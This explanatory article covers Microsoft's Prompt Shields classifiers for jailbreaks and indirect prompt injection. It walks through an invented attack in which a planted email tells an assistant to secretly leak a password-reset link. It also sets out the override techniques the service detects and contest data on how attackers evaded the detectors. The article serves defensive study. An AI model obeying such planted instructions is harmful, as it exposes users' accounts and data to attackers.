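# Microsoft Prompt Shields: Azure's classifiers for jailbreaks and prompt injection

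## What is Prompt Shields, and which attacks is it meant to detect?

Prompt Shields is a Microsoft service that checks text before it reaches a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and writing assistants) and flags attempts to manipulate the model. It is part of Azure AI Content Safety, a set of filters that Microsoft sells through its Azure cloud platform. A developer's application sends it a user's message, or a document that the model is about to read, through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). Prompt Shields then reports whether it detected an attack, using a classifier, which is a model trained to sort inputs into categories. Microsoft (2025) says it trained the classifier on known attack techniques in several languages and keeps updating it as new techniques appear.

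Prompt Shields looks for two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to drop its rules; Microsoft also calls this a user prompt attack or direct attack. In an indirect prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model processes for the user, such as an email, a web page or a software tool's output. Microsoft calls this a "document attack" in its documentation, and its engineers often use the abbreviation XPIA, for cross-prompt injection attack. The academic detector PromptShield and an open-source project called prompt-shield are unrelated to Microsoft's service.

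### Why text can attack a model

An application built on an LLM usually assembles the model's input from several sources. The developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, which set out the model's job and its limits. The user types a request, and the application often adds outside material for the model to work on. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Microsoft researchers, traces indirect prompt injection to the way the application joins these pieces into a single stream of text, which leaves the model no dependable way to tell who wrote which part. The paper draws on older security engineering, which keeps code (what the designers want the machine to execute) apart from data (what the machine merely handles), whereas an LLM receives both as text in the same input.

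Developers can mark the boundaries between trusted instructions and outside data by putting symbols around a document, labeling each part by its role, or warning the model in plain words not to obey what it reads there. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such measures as useful practice that falls short of a hard security boundary. The markings are more text in the same stream. In December 2024, Ho reported in a Microsoft feature, *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, that newer models were expected to improve on this single-stream design. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) still describes trusted instructions and outside data as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model operates on, passing through the same layers with no architectural barrier between them. Because the weakness comes from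 how the models work, developers cannot patch it like a bug in a single product, but they can add a separate check on the input.

### Eve's email to Bob

When Microsoft launched Prompt Shields, Zarfati (2024) illustrated the indirect attack with an invented example in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*. Bob's email program has a built-in AI assistant that can read his messages but cannot write any. He uses it every day to summarise long threads. Eve, the attacker, sends him a long, ordinary-looking email with instructions for the assistant near the bottom. The assistant is to search Bob's mailbox for a password-reset message, extract the link, and request a page from a web address that Eve controls, with the link encoded in the address. The instructions also tell it not to mention any of this.

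When Bob asks for a summary, the application fetches Eve's email and pastes it into a template that asks the model for a summary of at most fifty words. The model receives an instruction, then an email, then further instructions, and nothing in the input identifies the last ones as Eve's. If the model follows them, the request for her page sends the reset link to her server. She can then take over Bob's account, even though he sees only a summary.

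The attack works if the assistant can search the mailbox and open a web address, so Bob was vulnerable even though the assistant could not write email. Zarfati likens the result to cross-site scripting, an old web attack in which a visitor's browser runs code that an attacker has slipped into a page. Zarfati advises developers to treat keeping injected instructions out and restricting what the assistant can do as separate jobs.

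Researchers report data theft more widely than any other harm, but Microsoft also lists actions taken in the victim's name. An assistant with permission to send mail could send phishing links to the victim's colleagues, and the messages would pass the usual checks for forged senders because they came from the victim's account. An assistant that can run commands could run the attacker's commands with the victim's permissions. Many injections do no such damage, since the model may ignore the planted text or follow it without serious effect.

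*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, because a text can contain a planted instruction that the model never follows. Prompt Shields checks the text before the model answers, so it can only detect whether an injection is present. It would therefore be correct to flag Eve's email even if Bob's assistant would have ignored the instruction in it.

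### Two attackers, two ways in

The threat models for jailbreaks and indirect injections differ in who attacks, by what route and to what end. In a jailbreak, the user writes a message to make the model disregard its system prompt or safety training and produce something its developers meant it to refuse. In an indirect injection, a third party, who may never use the application, places instructions in content that the application fetches. If the attack works, the model uses the user's access rights to perform an action that the user didn't want.

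The two attacks also harm different parties. A jailbreak works against the developer's rules and gives the user what they wanted. In an indirect attack, the user is what Hines and colleagues call "an innocent bystander", and often the victim. Ho ranks the indirect attack as the greater risk because it can give outsiders a way to reach privileged information. She also gives a less dramatic example, in which hidden text on a résumé website pushes one applicant to the top of an automated screening.

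To recognise some attacks, a detector has to know where the text came from as well as what it says. Hines and colleagues give the example of a polite request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account. The request is legitimate when the account holder makes it, but it is attempted theft when it appears in a document that the account holder has asked the model to summarise. Zarfati makes the same point with a request to find important emails and forward them to an outside address. Prompt Shields therefore has one shield for what users type and another for documents. The document shield also has to catch typical jailbreak language, which counts as an indirect attack when a third party has put it in a document.

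Knowing the source of an instruction is also not enough to identify an attack, because honest documents such as manuals, meeting notes and emails from the boss often contain instructions. Hines and colleagues use the term "accidental" injection for cases where a model acts on a line that its writer intended for a human reader. One of the sample attacks in Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, the service's documentation page, is a line in a document that orders a post on the company blog announcing a security breach. A communications department could circulate much the same line after a real breach. The two cases differ in who wrote the line and whether the user would want it carried out, and a classifier may not be able to determine either from the text.

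Zarfati expects indirect attacks to be harder to detect than jailbreaks, because jailbreaks often contain telltale phrases, while an injected command can read like everyday correspondence. In *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety*, Microsoft says the service has "contextual awareness" that lets it tell real attacks from genuine prompts and so raise fewer false alarms, but it gives no figures there to support the claim.

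### What Microsoft counts as an attack

Microsoft's documentation lists four categories of attack for user prompts and ten for documents. The ten are the same four and six more.

| Category | What it covers | Where the service looks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing system rules | Demands that the model forget or disregard its rules, or become an assistant that has none | User prompts and documents |
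| Mock conversation | Invented dialogue, placed inside a single message, that directs the model to set its rules aside | User prompts and documents |
| Role-play | Giving the model a persona free of its usual limits, or treating it as having feelings and opinions | User prompts and documents |
| Encoding | Ciphers, altered characters or unusual styles of output, used to get round the rules | User prompts and documents |
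| Manipulated content | Commands to falsify, conceal or promote particular information | Documents |
| System access | Commands to open backdoors or obtain higher privileges | Documents |
| Information gathering | Commands to read, steal, alter or delete data | Documents |
| Availability | Commands that disable the model or one of its functions, or make it give wrong information | Documents |
| Fraud | Commands to cheat the user of money or passwords, or to act for the user without permission | Documents |
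| Malware | Commands to spread malicious software, for instance through links or emails | Documents |

The four shared categories mostly describe ways of addressing a model, and the six others describe what an attacker wants done. Eve's email shows why the second group is necessary. She asks for a password link, which counts as information gathering, without inventing a persona, using mock dialogue or telling the assistant to forget its rules. Zarfati sums up the document categories as any "out of place" command, which is probably the most accurate description of what the document shield has to recognise.

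Some of the definitions are broad. Taken literally, the definition of role-play covers a user who asks a chatbot how it feels today, and Microsoft's example of an encoding attack is a user who wants to talk only in URL encoding. Some products are built around such requests. The Korean company Wrtn, which Microsoft presents as a satisfied customer, offers AI companions with lifelike personalities. It values being able to switch Prompt Shields and the other filters on and off for different users.

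A plain request for harmful content is, in principle, different from an attack. Someone who asks outright for a hateful text isn't trying to get round the system's rules by any of the four routes, and Azure has other filters for hateful, violent and sexual material. But Microsoft's documentation blurs this distinction by including a scenario in which a marketing platform uses Prompt Shields to stop prompts that ask for defamation or hate speech. Anyone who measures the service has to choose between these readings, because testing it on bluntly harmful requests would measure something different from testing it on jailbreaks.

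### From Jailbreak Risk Detection to Prompt Shields

The service at first checked only user prompts. On 15 November 2023, *Azure AI Content Safety announces new features for generative AI scenarios* (Han, 2023) introduced a public preview of Jailbreak Risk Detection, initially available in two Azure regions. It already had the four categories that Microsoft lists for user prompts today, in almost the same words. Microsoft also announced a preview that day for customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, which provides access to OpenAI's models (Zarfati, 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*).

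On 28 March 2024, Microsoft renamed the feature Prompt Shields, added the detector for indirect attacks and released both in public preview. In the same announcement, it presented Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions. Prompt Shields became generally available in September 2024, although Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety* lists this under August.

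Prompt Shields is no longer limited to applications that call it directly. On 17 November 2026, in *Secure AI. Secure with AI. Introducing the next chapter of Azure Firewall*, Jain, Garg and Ramakrishnan announced that Microsoft's network firewall would use it to inspect prompts as they cross a company's network, starting with user prompt attacks. They said that more than 25 AI models assess each prompt in parallel. In 2024 Ho had called Prompt Shields "a fine-tuned model", in the singular, so results from the early versions may not reflect how the present one performs.

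### Three measures of a detector

Microsoft warns in its documentation that Prompt Shields may miss attacks and may flag legitimate prompts, and tells developers to add further checks. Three quantities recur in tests of how often each error happens.

Suppose an application handles 10,000 documents in a week, and 100 of them contain an attack. A detector flags 90 of those 100, along with 99 of the 9,900 harmless documents.

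- Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of real attacks that the detector flags: 90 out of 100, or 90 percent.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags: 99 out of 9,900, or 1 percent.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are real attacks: 90 out of 189, or about 48 percent.

More than half of this detector's alarms are false, even though it flags only one harmless document in a hundred, because harmless documents outnumber attacks by 99 to 1. Recall alone is easy to inflate, since a detector that flagged everything would have 100 percent recall. Precision depends heavily on the mix of inputs. With the same recall and false positive rate, this detector would have a precision of about 99 percent on a test set split evenly between attacks and harmless documents.

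## How does it check a request in Azure and in Copilot?

Developers can put Prompt Shields in front of a model by calling it as a separate service or by switching it on inside Microsoft Foundry (formerly Azure AI Foundry). Foundry is the platform where Microsoft's customers run models and agents, which are models that call software tools on their own. Bob's request for a summary of Eve's email takes a different path with each method.

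### A separate call before the model runs

When Bob asks for the summary, the application sends his request and Eve's email to Prompt Shields in a single call before joining them. According to Microsoft's quickstart guide, the call has one field for the user prompt and another for a list of documents. The service returns a true-or-false value called "attackDetected" for the prompt and one for each document. Here the right result would be false for Bob's request and true for the email. If Bob had asked about six emails, the application would get a separate result for each, so it could leave out Eve's and summarise the other five.

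The application has to keep the two texts separate until this check is over. If it first pasted the email into its template and sent the combined text as a user prompt, the service would classify Eve's words as though Bob had typed them.

Prompt Shields returns a verdict without a probability, an attack category or the position of the suspicious passage. By contrast, Azure's filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm grade text on a four-step scale from safe to high, according to Microsoft's documentation. Without a score from Prompt Shields, a developer cannot act only on the surest detections, and anyone who wants to know why the service flagged an email has to read it.

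The separate service also doesn't block anything by itself. Microsoft says the application must block the prompt or take other defensive action. The documented response contains no cleaned-up text, so the application has to remove Eve's instructions itself, although *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, a Microsoft guidance page for companies, says prompt shields "analyze and sanitize" incoming prompts.

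In its documentation for the 2024 preview, Microsoft limits each call to 10,000 characters for the user prompt and 10,000 for documents, and the service returns an error if either is longer. Ten thousand characters is roughly 1,600 words of English, and the long threads that Bob likes to have summarised could easily exceed that. The application has to split a longer thread across several calls, and the service judges each part separately. Microsoft also allows 1,000 requests every ten seconds, according to the same page, so the extra calls should not be a problem for most applications.

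### The check built into Foundry

In Foundry, the developer can set up a guardrail instead of writing the separate call. They choose which attacks it should look for and assign it to a model or an agent, and the platform then checks every request. According to Microsoft, Foundry looks for user prompt attacks in the user's input, and for document attacks in both the user's input and tool responses, meaning the text that a tool sends back to the model. An application that pastes Eve's email into the prompt delivers it as user input, while an assistant that finds the email with a mailbox search tool receives it as a tool response. A developer who has switched on only the check for user input would leave tool responses unchecked.

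In the Chat Completions API, which many applications use to hold conversations with a model, the built-in check runs on the latest user message. Microsoft advises developers to format their prompts so that the guardrails can distinguish system instructions, user input and the model's earlier output, which improves detection.

The developer also chooses whether Foundry annotates or blocks a request when it detects an attack. In annotate mode, it reports the attack but lets the request through. In the response, "detected" records whether the classifier found an attack, and "filtered" records whether Foundry blocked the text. If the classifier finds the attack in Eve's email, "detected" is true in both modes, but "filtered" is true only in block mode. If it misses the attack, both fields are false, as they would be for a harmless email.

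Annotating is useful during a trial period, when a developer wants to see how often the classifier flags ordinary traffic, but it protects Bob much less. In Microsoft's sample response, the annotations arrive together with the model's answer, so the model may already have processed Eve's instructions by the time the application reads the warning. The application can still discard the answer. With the separate API, it would have had the verdict before calling the model.

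Microsoft lets developers choose annotation alone for models, but the guardrail on an agent, which is still a preview feature, must also block. If it flags a tool response, the agent stops, and the flagged text doesn't enter its memory. An agent's guardrail also fully overrides the one on the underlying model, so document checks set up on the model won't apply if the agent's guardrail lacks them.

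Azure's defaults may differ for direct attacks and document attacks. A Microsoft employee, singhabhi (2025), says in *Protecting Azure AI Workloads using Threat Protection for AI* that Azure protects user prompts from direct attacks by default, but does not say the same of document attacks. Eve's attack is in a document, so a developer building Bob's assistant should check the setting for document attacks.

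To reduce false alarms, Microsoft advises switching from blocking to annotating, exempting trusted sources from document scanning, and reviewing which attack subtypes cause the trouble. Reviewing subtypes is hard because the response Microsoft documents has no field for them. Exempting trusted sources also carries a risk. If Bob's company exempted internal email, an attacker who got into a colleague's account could send instructions to Bob's assistant unchecked.

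### What Microsoft discloses about the classifier

Microsoft has published little about the classifier beyond its training on known attack techniques and its continual updates. It calls the classifier probabilistic, meaning that it makes attacks less likely to succeed but may miss some. Microsoft says it has trained and tested its models in eight languages: Chinese, English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Japanese and Portuguese. The list does not include Korean, the home language of Microsoft's customer Wrtn. Other languages may work, with varying quality. The 2024 preview supported only English.

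Microsoft does not disclose the architecture or training data of Prompt Shields. singhabhi refers to an optional binary classifier for jailbreaks, which fits the true-or-false output but doesn't identify the kind of model. Microsoft also hasn't explained how the more than 25 models it mentioned in November 2026 divide the work. Without access to the training data, outside researchers cannot tell whether it includes an attack in their test set.

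The updates also make the service harder to measure, because identical requests sent some months apart could get different verdicts. A caller has to give a version date in the API's address, but that date identifies the version of the interface, not the classifier. The quickstart guide doesn't describe a way to request a particular release of the classifier.

### Spotlighting

With spotlighting, which Microsoft now offers as part of Prompt Shields, the application changes the appearance of all outside text and tells the model, in the system prompt, not to follow instructions in text that looks that way. Unlike a classifier, spotlighting does not have to recognise Eve's instructions as an attack. Hines and colleagues, who introduced the method, describe three forms.

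Delimiting puts a marker before and after the document. Datamarking spreads a marker through the whole text, for instance by replacing every space with "^", so that "see you on Monday" becomes "see^you^on^Monday". Encoding rewrites the text in another notation that the model can read. In base-64, a standard way of writing data with letters, digits and a few symbols, "Hello Bob" becomes "SGVsbG8gQm9i". A capable model can summarise an email written like this, and the notation marks all of the text as coming from the email.

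To measure the effect, the Microsoft researchers generated 1,000 documents, each with a simple planted instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword, and gave them to three OpenAI models: text-davinci-003 and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. An attack counted as successful only if it took over the answer completely, so a normal summary that mentioned the strange instruction counted as a failed attack. The researchers saw the same trends with a looser measure that counted any influence on the answer.

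Simply telling GPT-3.5-Turbo not to take instructions from the document had almost no effect. The three forms of Spotlighting did better:

| Form | Attack success when GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised | Attack success when it answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | About half the starting rate of around 60% | No figure given |
| Datamarking | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Encoding | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Datamarking also reduced the rate to 1.0 percent for GPT-4 on questions, and to zero for text-davinci-003 on both tasks. The paper's main result, a fall from over 50 percent to below 2 percent, therefore describes encoding better than datamarking.

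The rates in the table are for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which often could not process encoded text properly. Encoding sharply lowered its scores on ordinary language tests, and the researchers advise against encoding for models of that generation. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most tests. Datamarking did no measurable harm to GPT-3.5-Turbo on four standard tests of question answering, film-review sentiment and word meaning. The researchers recommend datamarking as a minimum and encoding for the most capable models, after a check on the task at hand.

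All 1,000 attacks were variations on one crude trick, and none was adapted to the defence. The researchers warn that an attacker who knows the markers can easily defeat delimiting, and they don't recommend it. For datamarking, they suggest a new random marker for every request. An attacker has a 1 in *N*<sup>*k*</sup> chance of guessing a marker of *k* symbols, each drawn from a set of *N*. With five symbols from a set of 20, that is 1 in 3.2 million.

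This arithmetic covers only the guessing of the marker and leaves out the chance that the model will obey an instruction it has been told to ignore. The researchers explain why that chance remains by comparing their method with early telephone networks, which carried control signals and voices on the same line. Engineers moved the control tones to frequencies that speech didn't reach, which ended accidental interference, but hobbyists learned to imitate the tones and made free calls. The lasting fix was a separate channel for control signals. Spotlighting is like the change of frequency, and the researchers see no straightforward way to build a separate channel into current language models.

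The researchers also put a few examples of attacks in the system prompt, which cut the attack success rate to below 5 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo. They distrusted the result because such examples can only show known attacks, and their test attacks were also based on known ones. The same concern applies to a classifier trained on known techniques, which is a good reason to combine it with a method that treats all outside text alike.

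Microsoft's researchers admitted that they did not clearly understand why Spotlighting helps. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's engineers offered an explanation for one version, datamarking. They inserted a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body, and found that this works mainly because it breaks up the word fragments the model would otherwise read in the injected command. They expected it to do poorly against attacks in some languages. If they are right, datamarking's success depends less on the model recognizing who wrote the text than Microsoft's researchers supposed. Google's finding covers only inserted markers, so it doesn't explain why encoding works.

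Foundry's version of spotlighting encodes documents in base-64. It is off by default and works only with models that developers reach through the Chat Completions API. Microsoft doesn't charge extra for it, but base-64 writes every three bytes as four characters, so a document grows by a third. The customer pays for the extra tokens, and a large document may become too long for the model. The model sometimes mentions in its answer that the document was in base-64, which would puzzle Bob, who sees an ordinary email. Microsoft suggests telling the model in the system prompt not to mention it.

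Microsoft describes Spotlighting inconsistently. The post announcing the public preview presents it as a detector that picks out suspicious sentences, and includes a sample response with a risk level and a reason for each. The documentation describes only the encoding, as does the part of the research paper that Foundry's version follows. Developers who turn on the Foundry setting should expect encoded documents, not a list of findings.

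### Alerts in Defender for Cloud

Even when Prompt Shields blocks a malicious email to Bob, his company's security team will want to know about the attempt, so Microsoft has connected Prompt Shields to Defender for Cloud, its security monitoring service. When Prompt Shields flags or blocks a jailbreak attempt, Defender raises an alert. According to singhabhi, the alert contains the prompt as evidence, the user's details, the internet address, the system under attack and suggested steps for responding. The team can compare these alerts with others in the same portal to see, for example, whether several attempts came from one place.

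Defender's monitoring runs alongside the application, outside the request path, so it doesn't slow or stop requests. Only Prompt Shields or the application can block them. Defender also examines prompts and responses for other suspicious behaviour, but an attack the classifier misses will not produce a Prompt Shields alert.

### Checks on the network in Entra

Both Azure versions work only if the developer switches them on. In November 2025, Microsoft announced a preview of a feature that a company's administrators can apply to applications other people have built. It is part of Entra Internet Access, a service that routes employees' internet traffic through Microsoft's network. Microsoft says the feature works by "extending Azure AI Prompt Shields to the network layer". It was at first also called Prompt Shield, but by September 2026 its setup page used the name prompt injection protection,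 according to Entra Diff's *Protect enterprise generative AI apps with prompt injection protection* (2026).

*Microsoft Entra Global Secure Access* (Müller, 2026) describes the setup using ChatGPT as an example. A program on the employee's Windows computer sends web traffic to Microsoft's service, which decrypts it, checks the prompt and can block an attack before it reaches the chatbot. To find the prompt in the traffic, the service needs a description of how each application packages its messages, which Microsoft calls a conversation scheme. In the preview, Microsoft supplied schemes for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and six others, and administrators could add their own. The preview checked text but not files, did not support Gemini because of the way Gemini encodes requests, and cut off prompts after 10,000 characters.

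The network check would probably miss Eve's attack on Bob. His computer sends a harmless request for a summary. If the assistant then fetches Eve's email on the provider's own servers, the email never passes through the connection that Entra inspects. The check is better suited to jailbreaks that employees type or text they paste into a chatbot. An attack like Eve's needs a check inside the application, where the email and the request are combined.

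### What Microsoft says about Copilot

If Bob's assistant were Microsoft 365 Copilot, the one built into Outlook and Word, he would have to rely on whatever checks Microsoft had put inside it. Microsoft describes Prompt Shields and Spotlighting among several techniques that it uses internally and also offers to customers, but it doesn't say which of its products run which classifier. The examples it gives for Copilot in the same account are access controls, blocked data leaks and user consent, which are all meant to limit the damage after an injection has got through.

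Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* states that Content Safety, including its detection of jailbreaks and indirect attacks, serves both Microsoft's own products and outside customers, but it doesn't mention Copilot. It also lists functions that only Microsoft's own teams can use, including one that applies a customised detection policy to a whole conversation. Even if Copilot uses the same service, its checks may cover more of the conversation than the public API's do.

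Microsoft says the Entra feature also protects Microsoft 365 Copilot, but that check runs on the customer's network connection, outside Copilot, and only for customers who have bought and configured it. It is not evidence of what Copilot runs internally. Copilot may use the public classifier, a differently configured version of it, or another detector, so a detection rate measured on the public API cannot be assumed to apply to Copilot.

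## How many attacks does it detect, and how often is it wrong?

Microsoft's product pages for Prompt Shields and its post announcing general availability give neither a recall nor a false positive rate. On its Azure blog, Microsoft promises "an unparalleled level of protection" but doesn't compare the service with any other. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists improved classifiers, "including Prompt Shields", among the past year's work on prompt injection, but doesn't quantify the improvement. In a post about Prompt Shields, Microsoft cites a fall in attack success, but this is the Spotlighting result and doesn't measure the classifier's performance.

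Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for Azure AI Content Safety gives a reason for not publishing a rate. Customers use the service for different purposes and on different data, so "there's no universally applicable estimate of accuracy". Microsoft tells them to measure their own error rates and suggests starting with 50 examples per category. Fifty examples are enough to find large faults but not much else. A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 harmless emails could still have a false positive rate of about 6 percent, and a recall of 60 percent measured on 50 attacks could be off by 14 percentage points either way.

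A company can publish results on a named set of attacks even though no single rate would fit every customer. Microsoft's researchers have done this for a contest they ran.

### A contest against a simulated email assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (2025), by Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, describes a public challenge that closely resembles Eve's attack on Bob. Participants wrote an email to a simulated user whose assistant could read the mailbox and send messages. The user asked only for a summary or for information on some topic, but participants had to make the assistant send a particular text to a particular address. In the hardest of the four scenarios, the text had to include a profit forecast that the assistant could find only in another email.

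The contest drew 839 participants, who made 461,640 attempts with 208,095 distinct emails. The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and accounts for 370,724 of the attempts. The second ran in March and April 2025. Participants attacked two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, behind one of five defences:

- Prompt Shields
- Spotlighting
- an LLM judge, which is a general language model prompted to decide whether an email contains an attack
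- TaskTracker, a Microsoft research method that compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads the email, and looks for signs that the model has drifted from the user's task
- all of these together

Participants knew which defence they faced, and the organisers pointed them to public descriptions of how it worked. After each attempt, they learned whether the email had escaped detection, whether the assistant had tried to send a message, and whether the address and text were correct. Failed attempts carried no penalty. The organisers withheld the system prompt, the assistant's answers and the exact name of the email tool.

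The organisers strengthened the defences for the second phase. They used an updated Prompt Shields classifier, newer models for TaskTracker and a revised prompt for the judge. They also blocked attacks from the first phase and close paraphrases of them, and told the models to ignore instructions in emails.

### Recall in the contest

Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran every detector on the emails that had made an assistant call its email tool, whether or not a defence had caught them at the time. There were 25,323 of these attacks from phase 1 and 3,688 from phase 2. The test therefore leaves out clumsy attempts that no model would have followed.

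| Detector | Recall, phase 1 attacks | Recall, phase 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields, first version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Prompt Shields, updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3.5 | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The updated version of Prompt Shields missed about 8,200 attacks from the first phase and about 1,900 from the second, more than half of the second set. Microsoft's update raised recall by six or seven points on the same attacks. But both versions scored 18 or 19 points lower on the phase 2 attacks than on the phase 1 attacks, so the attackers improved more between the phases than the classifier did. All three versions of TaskTracker did better on the phase 2 attacks, which suggests that these emails had become harder to recognise from their wording in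 particular.

Many of the successful emails looked like ordinary office correspondence. One read like a colleague's reminder and offered pizza and beer as thanks. The wording alone gives a classifier little evidence of an attack. The researchers report that even a simple text classifier held attack success to 8 percent on AgentDojo, an older benchmark that builds its attacks from a few templates. A high detection rate on template attacks would therefore be weak evidence that a classifier can detect emails like these.

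### False alarms in the contest

The researchers measured false alarms on 1,000 emails from the archive of the energy company Enron, a standard collection of real business mail. Researchers were already using the archive by 2004, so none of the emails can be an attack on a language model. Prompt Shields flagged none of them, while the LLM judge flagged 5.0 percent and two versions of TaskTracker flagged 4.0 and 5.7 percent.

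The judge therefore catches more attacks but produces more false positives, and it costs much more to run. The organisers chose Prompt Shields over openly available classifiers partly because those had higher false positive rates at the time. The Enron result suggests that false positives are rare on forwarded threads and routine requests. It is weaker evidence about present-day mail in which colleagues discuss chatbots or paste in prompts, because the archive is too old to contain such messages.

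The classifier's recall also depends on its score threshold, which customers cannot see. When the researchers reran the detectors, they counted an email as an attack only if Prompt Shields or TaskTracker gave it a score of at least 0.99. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks and might have raised more false alarms. The public service does not return a score, so developers cannot tell how its threshold compares with the one the researchers used.

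Combining detectors and counting an alarm from any one of them raised recall on the phase 1 attacks to as much as 99.8 percent. Adding Prompt Shields helped more when the other detector was weaker. It raised recall from 88.1 to 92.4 percent for TaskTracker with Phi-4, but only from 99.4 to 99.6 percent for the judge. Combining detectors also increases false alarms. The full combination flagged 10 percent of the Enron emails, which the researchers consider too many for real use without further tuning.

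### How much work an attack took

Recall is measured per email, but a determined attacker can send many. The researchers therefore also calculated what share of the teams that tried a challenge eventually solved it, and how many attempts the successful teams made before solving it. The success rates below are for GPT-4o-mini in the profit-forecast scenario, while the attempt counts are averages over all the scenarios in phase 1.

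| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | Not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 |
| All combined | 16.6% | Not reported |

Sending 89 emails by hand takes a fair amount of work, but a script could do it easily. The number of emails also varied widely around that average, with a standard deviation of 426, so a few teams probably needed a great many attempts and most needed far fewer than 89. On the other hand, the average leaves out teams that gave up, and every team had feedback that Eve would not get from Bob's mailbox. In phase 2, no team got past the full combination when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini.

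Evading detection seems to have made the attacks less effective. In phase 1, the assistant called its email tool in 7,200 of about 180,000 undetected attempts (4 percent), compared with 34,000 of the 183,000 detected attempts (about 19 percent). These counts cover all the defences together, not Prompt Shields alone. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret the difference as a trade-off, in which wording that evades a detector is also less likely to influence the model.

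At least two other things probably widened the gap. Participants sometimes sent harmless emails to see how a defence reacted, and most of those would go undetected and do nothing. The contest also recorded every attempt against Spotlighting as undetected, because Spotlighting has no detector. With Phi-3 and a long list of emails, almost none of those attempts succeeded, possibly because the model could not handle the altered text. The trade-off may well be real, but the gap between 4 and 19 percent probably overstates it.

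Even a weak detector stops many attacks from people who try only once. Fewer than one attempt in a hundred succeeded at every step. In phase 1, about 24,400 attempts made the assistant send the right text to the right address, and detectors flagged about 21,400 of those.

### How far the contest results carry

Nearly all the attacks in the contest tried to trigger one action, sending an email. Attacks that delete files or plant false information might be worded in ways that are easier or harder for the classifier to detect. The recall figures also count many variants by the same teams, so one team that found a gap could add a large number of misses. Microsoft has not released the classifier, so outsiders can't rerun it, but they can check the calculations because the researchers published its output for every submission. Microsoft's own staff ran the test, and they had no commercial reason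 to make Prompt Shields look weak.

Both versions of the classifier date from early 2025 or before, and Microsoft has updated the service since. The attacks have also lost some effectiveness, though less than one might expect. When the researchers replayed them without any detector, they succeeded 58 percent of the time against GPT-4o and 22.8 percent against GPT-5 set to reason at length. GPT-5.4 then wrote 500 new attacks based on the participants' techniques, of which 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. Because later models follow fewer injected instructions, a miss by the classifier now does less damage on average, but some attacks still get past both the classifier and the model.

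### Tests by competing vendors

Three companies that sell rival detectors have published scores for Azure's service, and each ranks its own product first. The oldest of these tests is Lakera's Prompt Injection Test, or PINT, on which Azure scored 84.3 percent on 5 April 2024, eight days after Prompt Shields entered public preview (Lakera, 2024). PINT's leaderboard still showed that score in February 2025, when Lakera added Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails at 92.8 percent.

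PINT's 3,007 English inputs include known injections and jailbreaks, ordinary chats and documents, and harmless texts chosen because they resemble attacks. Lakera keeps the data private so that nobody can train on it, and says it never trains its own detector directly on any of the inputs. But some of the inputs come from Lakera's own collection of attacks, including an online game it runs, so its detector may be better suited to them than Microsoft's.

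The detection rate was much lower in the other two tests. Johnston (2025), in *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary*, reports results for the security company Alice on more than 28,000 prompts in 13 languages. GuardionAI's undated *Prompt Security Leaderboard* covers 30 categories of attack, including gradually escalating conversations and automated attacks that adapt after each response.

| Test | Result for Azure | Result for the vendor's own product |
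|---|---|---|
| Lakera | Score of 84.3% | Score of 98.1% |
| Alice | Recall 27.3%, false positives 2.8% | Recall 82.6%, false positives 5.4% |
| GuardionAI | Recall 27.9%, false positives 2.4% | Recall 84.6%, false positives 16.3% |

Part of the gap between 84 and 28 percent arises because the two numbers measure different things. Lakera publishes one score for attacks and harmless inputs together, so a detector also raises its score by not flagging harmless text. Alice's figures imply that about 35 percent of its prompts were attacks, and that Prompt Shields classified roughly 73 percent of all the prompts correctly while catching only 27 percent of the attacks. Lakera does not publish separate scores for attacks and harmless inputs, so its 84.3 percent should not be read as recall, the share of attacks caught.

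The choice of attacks probably explains more. Alice includes prompts that aim to produce hate speech or misinformation, and Azure has separate filters for some of that content. Alice also includes prompts in Hebrew, Korean and Russian, which Microsoft doesn't list among its tested languages. GuardionAI includes attacks that build gradually over a conversation. These are hard to detect for any check that looks at one message at a time, since each message may be harmless by itself. GuardionAI does not explain how much of the conversation it passed to each product. Both tests also seem to consist mainly of text a user would type, whereas the LLMail-Inject contest tested instructions hidden in email.

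The two nearly identical recall figures may agree by chance, because the same two companies got very different results for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. Johnston reports a recall of 46.3 percent for that product, and GuardionAI reports 5.7 percent. The low false positive rate for Prompt Shields is easier to believe, because it fits the Enron result and a rival has no reason to understate it. Microsoft appears to have tuned the classifier to avoid false alarms, even if it misses attacks as a result. GuardionAI's own product catches three times as many attacks as Prompt Shields but flags about one harmless input in six.

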